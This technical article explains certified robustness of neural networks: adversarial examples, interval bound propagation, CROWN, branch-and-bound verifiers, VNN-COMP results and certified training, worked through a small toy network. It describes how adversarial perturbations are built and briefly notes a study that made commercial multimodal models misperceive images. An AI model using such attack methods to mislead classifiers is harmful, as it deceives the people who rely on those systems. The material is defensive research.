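# Certified robustness of neural networks in training, testing and deployment

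## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's predicted class for a particular input stays the same under every change to that input up to a stated size. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found in the early 2010s that a neural network that sorts photographs accurately will often change its answer when someone adjusts the pixels by amounts too small to see. Testing can find harmful adjustments but cannot rule them out, because even a small image allows far more adjustments than anyone could try. A certificate covers all adjustments up to the stated size at once, through reasoning about the network's arithmetic.

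### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a score for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the highest score minus the second highest. If an image gets 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse, the network predicts cat with a margin of 3. The network computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum. This function is most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

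An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. For every image they tried, on networks for handwritten digits and for photographs, they found an altered version that a person could hardly tell from the original. On the digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, alterations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

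Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on a weighted sum. Suppose an attacker changes every input number by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every change then raises the sum, and the total increase is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With ε = 0.007 and weights averaging 0.01 in size, the sum rises by more than 10, although no input number changes by more than 0.007. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, 0.007 was the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Random noise has little effect because its changes to the sum mostly cancel.

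Neural networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples after a decade of larger models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used long-known attack methods to make commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, misperceive images.

### Perturbation balls and local robustness

A proof has to define "slightly" exactly. The usual definition is a *perturbation ball*, which contains all inputs within distance ε of a given input, in a stated norm. Most papers use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For inputs made of two numbers, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

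A radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm. Brightening every pixel of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.28 in the ℓ2 norm. Brightening just one pixel by 0.28 has the same ℓ2 size, but its ℓ∞ size is 28 times as large. Neither norm exactly matches what people can see. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) concedes that "imperceptible" is difficult to define formally and treats the ℓ∞ ball as a common stand-in.

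A classifier F is *locally robust* at an input x, for a norm and a radius ε, when

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x), for every input x′.

This condition does not include the true label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. The condition also applies to one input at a time. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) identifies two drawbacks of this. Robustness at one input need not carry over to unchecked inputs, and someone has to choose ε, even though an input that truly lies near the border between two classes should tolerate only a tiny ε.

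*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), writes the same condition as a minimisation, which makes it easier to calculate. The quantity to minimise, over all inputs in the ball, is the true class's score minus a given rival's. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no input in the ball changes the prediction. The true class is the same as the predicted class whenever the network is right. Most certifiers work with this minimum or a provable lower bound on it.

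Local robustness holds for ε up to the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and fails for larger ε. This distance is the input's true radius.

### A network small enough to check by hand

For real networks the true radius is usually out of reach, so it helps to have one where it is not. The following network has two inputs and two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
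- m = h1 + h2 − 1

The network predicts class A if m is positive and class B otherwise. We can treat h1 + h2 as the score for A and 1 as a fixed score for B, so m is the margin whenever the prediction is A. At the test input (1, 0.5), h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5, so m = 1 and the network predicts A.

How far can an attacker move both coordinates, each by at most ε, before the class changes? The ReLU never outputs less than it receives, so h1 is at least x1 + x2 and h2 is at least x1 − x2. Adding the two cancels x2 and leaves h1 + h2 ≥ 2x1, hence m ≥ 2x1 − 1. Inside the ball x1 is at least 1 − ε. The score therefore satisfies

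m ≥ 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε,

which is positive for every ε below 0.5. No input closer than 0.5 can belong to class B.

An input at a distance of exactly 0.5 changes the prediction. Lowering x1 to 0.5 and keeping x2 fixed gives the point (0.5, 0.5), where h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so m = 0 and the prediction is B. The true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5.

In this example, the ℓ2 radius is the same as the ℓ∞ radius. Every ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of equal radius, so the proof for the ℓ∞ ball also covers the ℓ2 ball. The counterexample changes only one coordinate, so its ℓ2 distance is also 0.5. The two radii differ for most inputs and most networks.

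### Sound and complete certifiers

A *certifier* automates this kind of argument. It takes a classifier, an input and a radius, tries to prove local robustness, and reports success or failure. A success is a *certificate* for that input, norm and radius. The *certified radius* is the largest ε for which the certifier succeeds at the input. It can be found by binary search, rerunning the certifier with a larger ε after each success and a smaller one after each failure.

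A certifier is *sound* if it never reports success where the classifier is not locally robust. Its certified radius is therefore never larger than the true one. Without soundness, a certificate would not prove robustness, and *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "certificate" in a sense that requires it. Some certifiers rely on random sampling and accept a small, stated probability of a false success, such as one in a thousand.

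A certifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it succeeds wherever the classifier is locally robust. When a sound and complete certifier finishes and reports failure, some input in the ball must have a different class, and the certifier usually returns such an input. Katz and colleagues built a sound and complete certifier, called Reluplex, for ReLU networks. Complete methods use the fact that each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0. Once that choice is fixed for every unit, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But the number of cases grows quickly, from at most four in the toy network to as many as 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

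Reluplex avoids splitting most of these cases, but it is still slow. Katz and colleagues tested how far the scores of a 300-unit network for aircraft collision avoidance could move within a small ball around one input. The slowest of these queries took 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours, without parallel processing. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. A complete certifier that hits its time limit does not establish whether the network is robust around the input.

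Most certifiers in practical use are therefore *incomplete*. They replace the smallest margin in the ball with a lower bound that takes less computation. If the bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and the certifier succeeds. If the bound is zero or negative, the true minimum may still be positive, or it may not. In the toy network at ε = 0.4, the smallest m in the ball is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the prediction is safe. Suppose a fast certifier can prove only that m is at least −0.3. This bound is correct and the certifier is sound, but it fails to certify an input where no attack exists.

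The slack arises because these methods save time by enlarging the set of values that the hidden units can take into a set with a simpler shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the enlarged set may contain "fake activations" that no real input produces, but must never leave out a real one. A proof that covers the larger set therefore covers the real values too. A class change found in the larger set may occur only among the fake activations, in which case no attacker can cause it.

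Trained networks show the same gap. Li and colleagues report that complete certifiers can establish high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences, but most incomplete certifiers cannot. A low certified radius can therefore result from a fragile network or a loose certifier, and the radius alone is not enough to tell which. Splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately tightens the result. With enough splitting, an incomplete method becomes complete, but the running time increases. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes this scheme under its usual name, branch and bound.

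A model can also be easy to certify without being robust. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, so a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the class boundary. If the classifier's margins are small, the certified distances will be tiny.

### Why surviving attacks is weaker evidence

An attack instead tries to disprove robustness by searching the ball for an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Finding one proves that the classifier is not locally robust there. If the search fails, a different attack or different settings might still find one.

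At ε = 0.51, just past the toy network's true radius, inputs of class B fill about half a percent of the square around (1, 0.5). An attacker who tries a hundred random points in the square will find none of these inputs about 61% of the time and may conclude that the prediction is safe. Against the same network, an attacker who computes the direction in which m falls fastest and takes a single step that way reaches (0.49, 0.5), where m = −0.01, and succeeds. For a given input, then, attacks can only give upper bounds on the true radius and certificates only lower bounds.

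Researchers repeatedly published defences for neural networks that withstood known attacks, only for someone to break them with a better attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without certificates from one leading conference and broke six completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen more and circumvented every one, although nearly all had been tested against attacks designed for the defence in question, which was by then the recommended practice.

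One common cause was that a defence made adversarial perturbations harder for an attack to find without removing them. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the scores change fastest, and a defence can make the gradient useless for this search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that attacks may then fail even though the space of adversarial perturbations is no smaller than before.

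Athalye and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs but comes with no proof. Their attacks did not invalidate the robustness that its inventors had reported, but a later attack still could. Raghunathan and colleagues said they turned to proofs because of the cycle of defence and attack. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error on the test set above 35%. The network's error on unaltered digits was 4.2%, so the guarantee was weak by everyday standards, but it covered every attack within that pixel limit, including ones not yet invented.

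### Training, testing and deployment

"Certified defence" can refer to work on a classifier in training, testing or deployment, and Mangal and colleagues separate these stages. In training, the aim is to choose weights for which a certifier will often succeed. In testing, the aim is to measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose classification is certified not to change within ε. In deployment, inputs arrive without labels, and the question is whether to answer each one or abstain because the certifier failed.

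## Proving robustness by bounding each layer

A certifier can compute a lower bound on the margin directly from a network's weights. It starts with the range that each input number can take inside the perturbation ball. From these ranges it computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on until it reaches the margin. Methods of this kind differ in how much information they carry from layer to layer, and carrying more gives a tighter bound but takes longer.

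### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. A convenient way to store them is as a centre c and a radius r, so that the unit's value lies between c − r and c + r. For an ℓ∞ ball, the centre starts as the input itself and the radius starts as ε for every input coordinate.

An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. IBP updates the centre and the radius separately:

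- c′ = Wc + b
- r′ = |W|r

Here |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs don't affect the radius because each input number can move in either direction. A number that moves by up to r shifts the weighted sum by up to r times the size of its weight, and in the worst case all the shifts add up.

The ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range. A range from l to u becomes a range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

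The toy network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and m = h1 + h2 − 1. At the test input (1, 0.5), the centres of the two weighted sums are 1.5 and 0.5. Every weight has size 1, so both radii are 2ε. While ε is at most 0.25, neither range extends below zero and the ReLUs change nothing. The last layer adds the two radii, which gives

m ≥ 1 − 4ε.

This bound is positive only for ε below 0.25. For larger ε, the lower bound of h2 stays at 0 while that of h1 keeps falling, so the bound becomes 0.5 − 2ε, which is negative. IBP therefore certifies a radius of 0.25 at an input whose true radius is 0.5. At ε = 0.4 it gives a lower bound of −0.3, the value used in the earlier example of a sound certifier that fails on a robust input.

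### Where the looseness comes from

IBP computes exact ranges for h1 and h2, and the error arises when it adds them. h1 is smallest when x2 is lowest, and h2 is smallest when x2 is highest. No single input minimizes both, but IBP adds the two minima as if one did.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give the general rule for a chain of linear steps. IBP multiplies the absolute values of the matrices, whereas the tightest possible box uses the absolute value of their product. The toy network is such a chain as long as both ReLUs pass their inputs through. Multiplying the output weights (1, 1) by the first layer's matrix gives (2, 0), because x2 cancels, so the margin can fall by only 2ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which gives (2, 2), so its bound falls by 4ε. If all the weights are nonnegative, no terms can cancel and IBP gives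 the tightest box.

The error can compound with depth. Xie and Alanwar describe a system that repeatedly rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a small disturbance proportional to ε. The pair stays within about 4.7ε of zero, but the IBP box grows at every step because only a larger upright square can contain a rotated one. The box's radius is about 93ε after 20 steps and grows without limit.

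### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. The best-known version is CROWN, from 2018. Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. If the range of a ReLU's input does not cross zero, the ReLU is linear over that range and there is no error. If the range runs from a negative l to a positive u, two lines enclose the ReLU:

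αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

CROWN starts at the margin and works backwards through the network, replacing each ReLU with a linear bound. To keep the bound on the margin valid, it uses the lower line where the unit adds to the margin and the upper line where it subtracts. The result is a linear function of the inputs alone, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel before CROWN takes the minimum over the ball.

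In the toy network at ε = 0.3, the input to h1 lies between 0.9 and 2.1, so h1 is simply x1 + x2. The input to h2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1. With α = 1, the lower line for h2 is x1 − x2, and

m ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 1 = 2x1 − 1 ≥ 0.4.

IBP's bound at this radius is −0.1, so the relaxation certifies an input that IBP cannot. This depends on the slope, because with α = 0 the bound is x1 + x2 − 1, whose minimum is again −0.1. CROWN picks α by a simple rule, which gives 1 here because u is larger than |l|. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time without making the certificate unsound.

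For some inputs to the same network, no choice of slope makes the bound exact. At (0, 0) both hidden units are 0 and the network predicts class B, with a margin of 1 − h1 − h2. The margin shrinks as the hidden units grow, so its lower bound depends on the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. At ε = 0.4 the input to each ReLU runs from −0.8 to 0.8, and the upper line is (z + 0.8)/2. The two lines add up to x1 + 0.8, which can reach 1.2, so the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin. IBP gives −0.6, and the true minimum is 0.2. At this input IBP certifies every radius below 1/4 and the relaxation every radius below 1/3, but the true radius is 1/2.

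### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative. Branch and bound removes it by treating the two possibilities as separate cases. It bounds the margin in each case. A positive bound proves that case robust, and the method splits the others again.

For the input (1, 0.5) at ε = 0.3, IBP's bound of −0.1 does not prove robustness. Only h2's input can be either positive or negative, so one split is enough.

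- If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 2x1 − 1. Since x1 is at least 0.7, m is at least 0.4.
- If x1 − x2 is at most 0, then h2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2 − 1. In this case x2 is at least as large as x1, so both are at least 0.7 and m is again at least 0.4.

Every input in the ball falls into one of these cases, so the prediction is robust.

The second case works only because the certifier uses the condition that defines it. Without that condition, x1 + x2 − 1 could fall to −0.1, at the point (0.7, 0.2), which belongs to the first case. A method called β-CROWN builds such conditions into the linear bound. It adds the condition to the margin with a multiplier β, which must not be negative:

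m ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 + β(x1 − x2).

This holds in the second case because x1 − x2 is not positive there, so the added term cannot raise the right-hand side. Changing β from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into 2x1 − 1 and raises the minimum from −0.1 to 0.4.

The harder input, (0, 0) at ε = 0.4, needs two splits. When the input to h1 is negative, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. When the input to h1 is positive, the relaxation still gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin. Splitting this case on h2 leaves two linear problems, both with a margin of at least 0.2, so the margin is positive in all three cases and the proof is complete.

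The search stops early if it finds an input that the network assigns to a different class. Otherwise it continues until it has closed every case or run out of time. The method is complete because fixing the sign of every uncertain ReLU leaves only linear problems.

The order of the splits affects how many cases the certifier must check. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes one rule, which is to compute quick bounds for the subproblems each possible split would create, then choose the split with the tightest bounds. Some certifiers split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, which works well for networks with few inputs.

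The leading certifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. According to its developers in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it runs linear relaxation on a graphics processor (GPU), tunes the slopes and applies β-CROWN after each split. It can also add constraints, called cutting planes, that tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can instead pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general program that optimises over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together.

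### Why some networks may stay out of reach

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", is satisfied. One ReLU can test a clause. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression

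1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3))

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Other ReLUs can rule out values strictly between 0 and 1. An input that makes the network report every clause as satisfied is then a solution to the puzzle, so a fast general verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification software, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all 100, with about 100 seconds for each.

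The difficulty of proving a property often depends more on the number of ReLUs with uncertain sign than on the total number, because the others need no splits. The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more ReLUs with uncertain sign, which makes the same property harder to prove. A larger ε also makes more signs uncertain. In the toy network at (1, 0.5), both signs are fixed for ε up to 0.25, and the sign of h2 becomes uncertain beyond that.

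The theorem therefore means that nobody can guarantee in advance that a complete certifier will finish in a reasonable time on a large network, although it may do so for some queries.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP gives the broadest evidence of what current verifiers can do. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Many of the properties concern local robustness, and others concern the behaviour of controllers, databases or power systems. The organisers run all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 because verifiers can have bugs.

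Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won that year's main track, solving 2,575 of about 2,700 instances (95%). NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The 2026 main track had 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 (94%). Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

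These totals make the problem look easier than it is. Almost a third of the 2026 instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without safeNLP its share drops to 91%. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more, as these figures from Ladner and colleagues show:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Instances | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
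|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| ViT | Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classifier, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
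| VGGNet-16 | Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 min on average | 100% |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much faster verification has become. Katz and colleagues studied these collision-avoidance networks, and some of the original queries took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Progress on image classifiers is slower. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of instances in 2025 and 80% in 2026, with the same two networks and time limit but a new random draw of images.

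Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, but that benchmark leaves out nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would rarely be detected. VGGNet-16 is about 2,000 times as large, but its properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input numbers, and a proof for one pixel covers very little. It is the largest network in the competition, but current language models are far larger.

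The shares do not translate directly into certified accuracy, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed easy cases. CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT exclude instances that plain CROWN can prove. Developers can also tune their tools to the benchmarks, which an ordinary user may lack the expertise to do.

The competition also gives a rough measure of how much branching helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Removing easy cases exaggerates this gap. On a benchmark of malware classifiers that kept its easy cases, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

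Networks trained for certification can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. These timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing. For one wide network at ε = 2/255, it timed out on 14% of that network's images.

### Training, testing and live queries

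Speed matters most in training, which passes over tens of thousands of images many times. The bound must also respond smoothly enough to changes in the weights for gradient methods to work. IBP suits training well because it takes two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius, which is roughly the computation needed for two ordinary predictions. Xie and Alanwar note that it underlies most certified training. Its looseness matters less here than on an ordinary network, because training on the IBP bound also pushes the weights towards values for which the bound is tight. CROWN gives a better bound but takes more computation, since it also needs ranges for the hidden units and obtains them by working backwards from each layer in turn. Branch and bound is far too slow to run in full at every training step. At one second per image, 200 passes over 50,000 images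 would take almost four months.

Branch and bound is well suited to test sets because the certifier processes each image only once and nobody is waiting for the answer. It makes sense to run a quick attack and IBP or CROWN first, then spend the remaining time on the images they leave undecided. Images still undecided at the time limit count as uncertified, even though some of them are robust.

Running several verifiers can reduce that number. König tested eight complete verifiers from around 2022 on 79 networks and found that they complemented one another. Of 2,500 instances with ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of five CPU-based tools solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42 of those. A proof from one tool is enough if that tool is sound. CPU-based tools can also check a different image on each core, whereas one query typically occupies a whole GPU.

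A live query has a deadline, so predictable running time matters as well as tightness. IBP and CROWN do a fixed amount of work for a given network, but branch and bound's running time varies between queries. In the test of six image classifiers, queries on the same network took from under 10 seconds to more than 1,000. A service that has to answer in a fraction of a second can run IBP or CROWN first and spend any remaining time on branch and bound. Stopping branch and bound early is safe if the service treats an unfinished proof as a failure and abstains.

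## Training on a bound of the worst-case loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of labelled examples. The usual loss does not include altered inputs, and the resulting networks are generally neither robust nor easy to certify. Certified training uses a loss that also depends on the perturbation ball around each example.

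### The min-max objective

For an example whose class is known, let zᵢ be the correct class's score minus the score of class i. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It is close to 0 when the correct class leads by a wide margin, and it grows as other classes catch up. With two classes and a correct prediction, it becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin.

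Robust training looks for weights θ that solve a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of max L(x′, y; θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the highest loss at any input in the ball, and the outer minimisation makes that loss small on average. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and a training run would have to do it millions of times, so every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute.

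Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at an input that an attack finds. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the ball whenever it leaves. The loss at any input in the ball is at most the inner maximum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on that maximum.

IBP training uses interval bound propagation to compute a lower bound on each zᵢ, then substitutes these bounds into L. Because L rises when any zᵢ falls, the result is an upper bound on the inner maximum.

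The toy network illustrates both bounds. Suppose class A is correct at the input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2. The exact worst case is at x1 = 0.8, where the margin is 0.6, but a weak attack might stop at (0.9, 0.5).

| Quantity | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Weak attack | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Exact worst case | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| IBP bound | 0.2 | 0.598 |

A stronger attack would close the part of the gap that comes from underestimating the worst-case loss. The rest comes from the looseness of IBP, and only different weights or a different bound can close it.

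### The training procedure

Minimising the IBP loss at full ε from the first step tends to fail. In a network with random weights, the intervals widen quickly from layer to layer, so the loss is very large. Training can easily lower it by shrinking all the weights towards zero, but the network then gives every class the same score, whatever the input. With ten classes, the resulting loss is ln 10, or about 2.3.

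Trainers avoid this by starting with an easier problem. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes the procedure, it can begin with a few warm-up epochs (passes through the training set) on the clean loss alone. A ramp-up phase follows, in which ε grows from 0 to its target. The original IBP method also changes the loss during this phase. It minimises

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

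and lowers κ from 1 to 0. The network thus learns to classify first and to keep its intervals narrow later. The first version of this method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs.

Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule in 2021 with a new initialisation and regularisation. The initialisation sets the starting weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate through the network, and the regularisation stabilises the ramp-up phase. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most affine layers they measured widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Many trainers also add an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the weights and so discourages this growth directly.

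Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ε = 2/255, they trained for 160 epochs in total, starting with one epoch at ε = 0 and then 80 epochs of ramp-up. For ε = 8/255, they lengthened the ramp-up to 120 epochs and the whole run to 240. The training radius can differ from the certification radius. For handwritten digits certified at 0.1, they trained at 0.2.

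### Why loose bounds train better

In most experiments, CROWN trains worse networks than IBP, although its bound on the worst-case loss is generally tighter. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network for handwritten digits with five relaxations and certified each result with the relaxation used in training. On an ordinary network, IBP was the loosest of the five and CROWN the tightest, but at ε = 0.3 the IBP-trained network reached 86.8% certified accuracy and the CROWN-trained network 70.2%. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested.

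With the same weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every input that a looser one certifies, so the best result possible with the tighter relaxation must be at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that training on tighter relaxations gives worse results because gradient descent finds worse weights, and they give two reasons why it does.

One difficulty in training on tight bounds is that some of them jump as the weights change. Consider an input x between −1 and 1 and an output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight between −1 and 1. The lowest possible output is 1, and IBP finds this value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line. When w is at most 0, the line has slope 0 and the bound is also 1. When w is positive, the line has slope 1 and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to nearly 0 as w rises past 0. The gradient before the jump doesn't reflect this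 drop, so a training step can land where the bound is much looser. In a real network, a jump is possible at every ReLU.

The second reason is that tight bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, the IBP bounds change as piecewise linear functions of δ, whereas CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ because the slope of its upper line, u/(u − l), depends on the weights. Jovanović and colleagues derive a formula that gives a degree of up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer. This is a worst case, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

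They also tried to repair the tight relaxations by removing the jumps, but this usually made a relaxation looser or more complicated, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP. Smoothing the loss was more successful. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that, with smoothing, tight relaxations outperformed the best existing methods in many settings on the same network architecture. This supports the view that the difficulty lies in the optimisation.

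CROWN-IBP, an earlier method, avoids part of the problem by changing relaxations during training. It uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final margins, then gradually shifts weight from these bounds to pure IBP bounds during ramp-up. A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the CROWN-IBP loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss throughout training. According to Jovanović and colleagues, CROWN-IBP often does better than IBP alone.

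Difficult optimisation explains why tight bounds do badly. The loose IBP bound does well because IBP training tightens it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines this effect in detail. In the toy network, the two weights on x2 are 1 and −1. If they shrink together to a and −a, their contributions to the margin at (1, 0.5) cancel, so the exact worst case does not change. But the IBP bound on the margin becomes 1 − (2 + 2a)ε. As a falls from 1 to 0, the IBP loss at ε = 0.2 falls from 0.598 to 0.437, the exact worst-case loss.

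With a = 0, the network's output does not depend on x2. At (0, 2), the original network has a margin of 1 for class A, whereas the new one predicts class B. If A is correct there, the change that tightened the bound has also introduced a classification error.

Mao and colleagues prove a general version for networks without ReLUs. With two layers, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. If IBP is exact and none of the weights or input-output effects is zero, one can choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 effects in a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, and these determine the rest.

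To measure the same thing in trained networks, they define *tightness* as the width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. The toy network's tightness is 0.5 at (1, 0.5), and exact bounds would give 1. For a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, they report:

| Training method | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
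| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

IBP training made the bounds far tighter than adversarial training did, but lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. SABR, described below, produced much looser bounds than IBP but had a higher certified accuracy. High tightness is therefore unnecessary when the final check uses a stronger certifier than IBP. At ε = 8/255, however, SABR's tightness rose to 0.950, and its certified accuracy was 31.2%, almost the same as IBP's 31.0%.

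The architecture matters too. Mao and colleagues found that adding layers stopped helping after the seventh, while widening the layers continued to help, with diminishing returns. This fits the popularity of CNN7, a seven-layer network, in this field. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable by IBP can approximate any continuous function. An accurate, IBP-certifiable network may therefore exist for a given task, but the proof does not make it easier to find by gradient descent.

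### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

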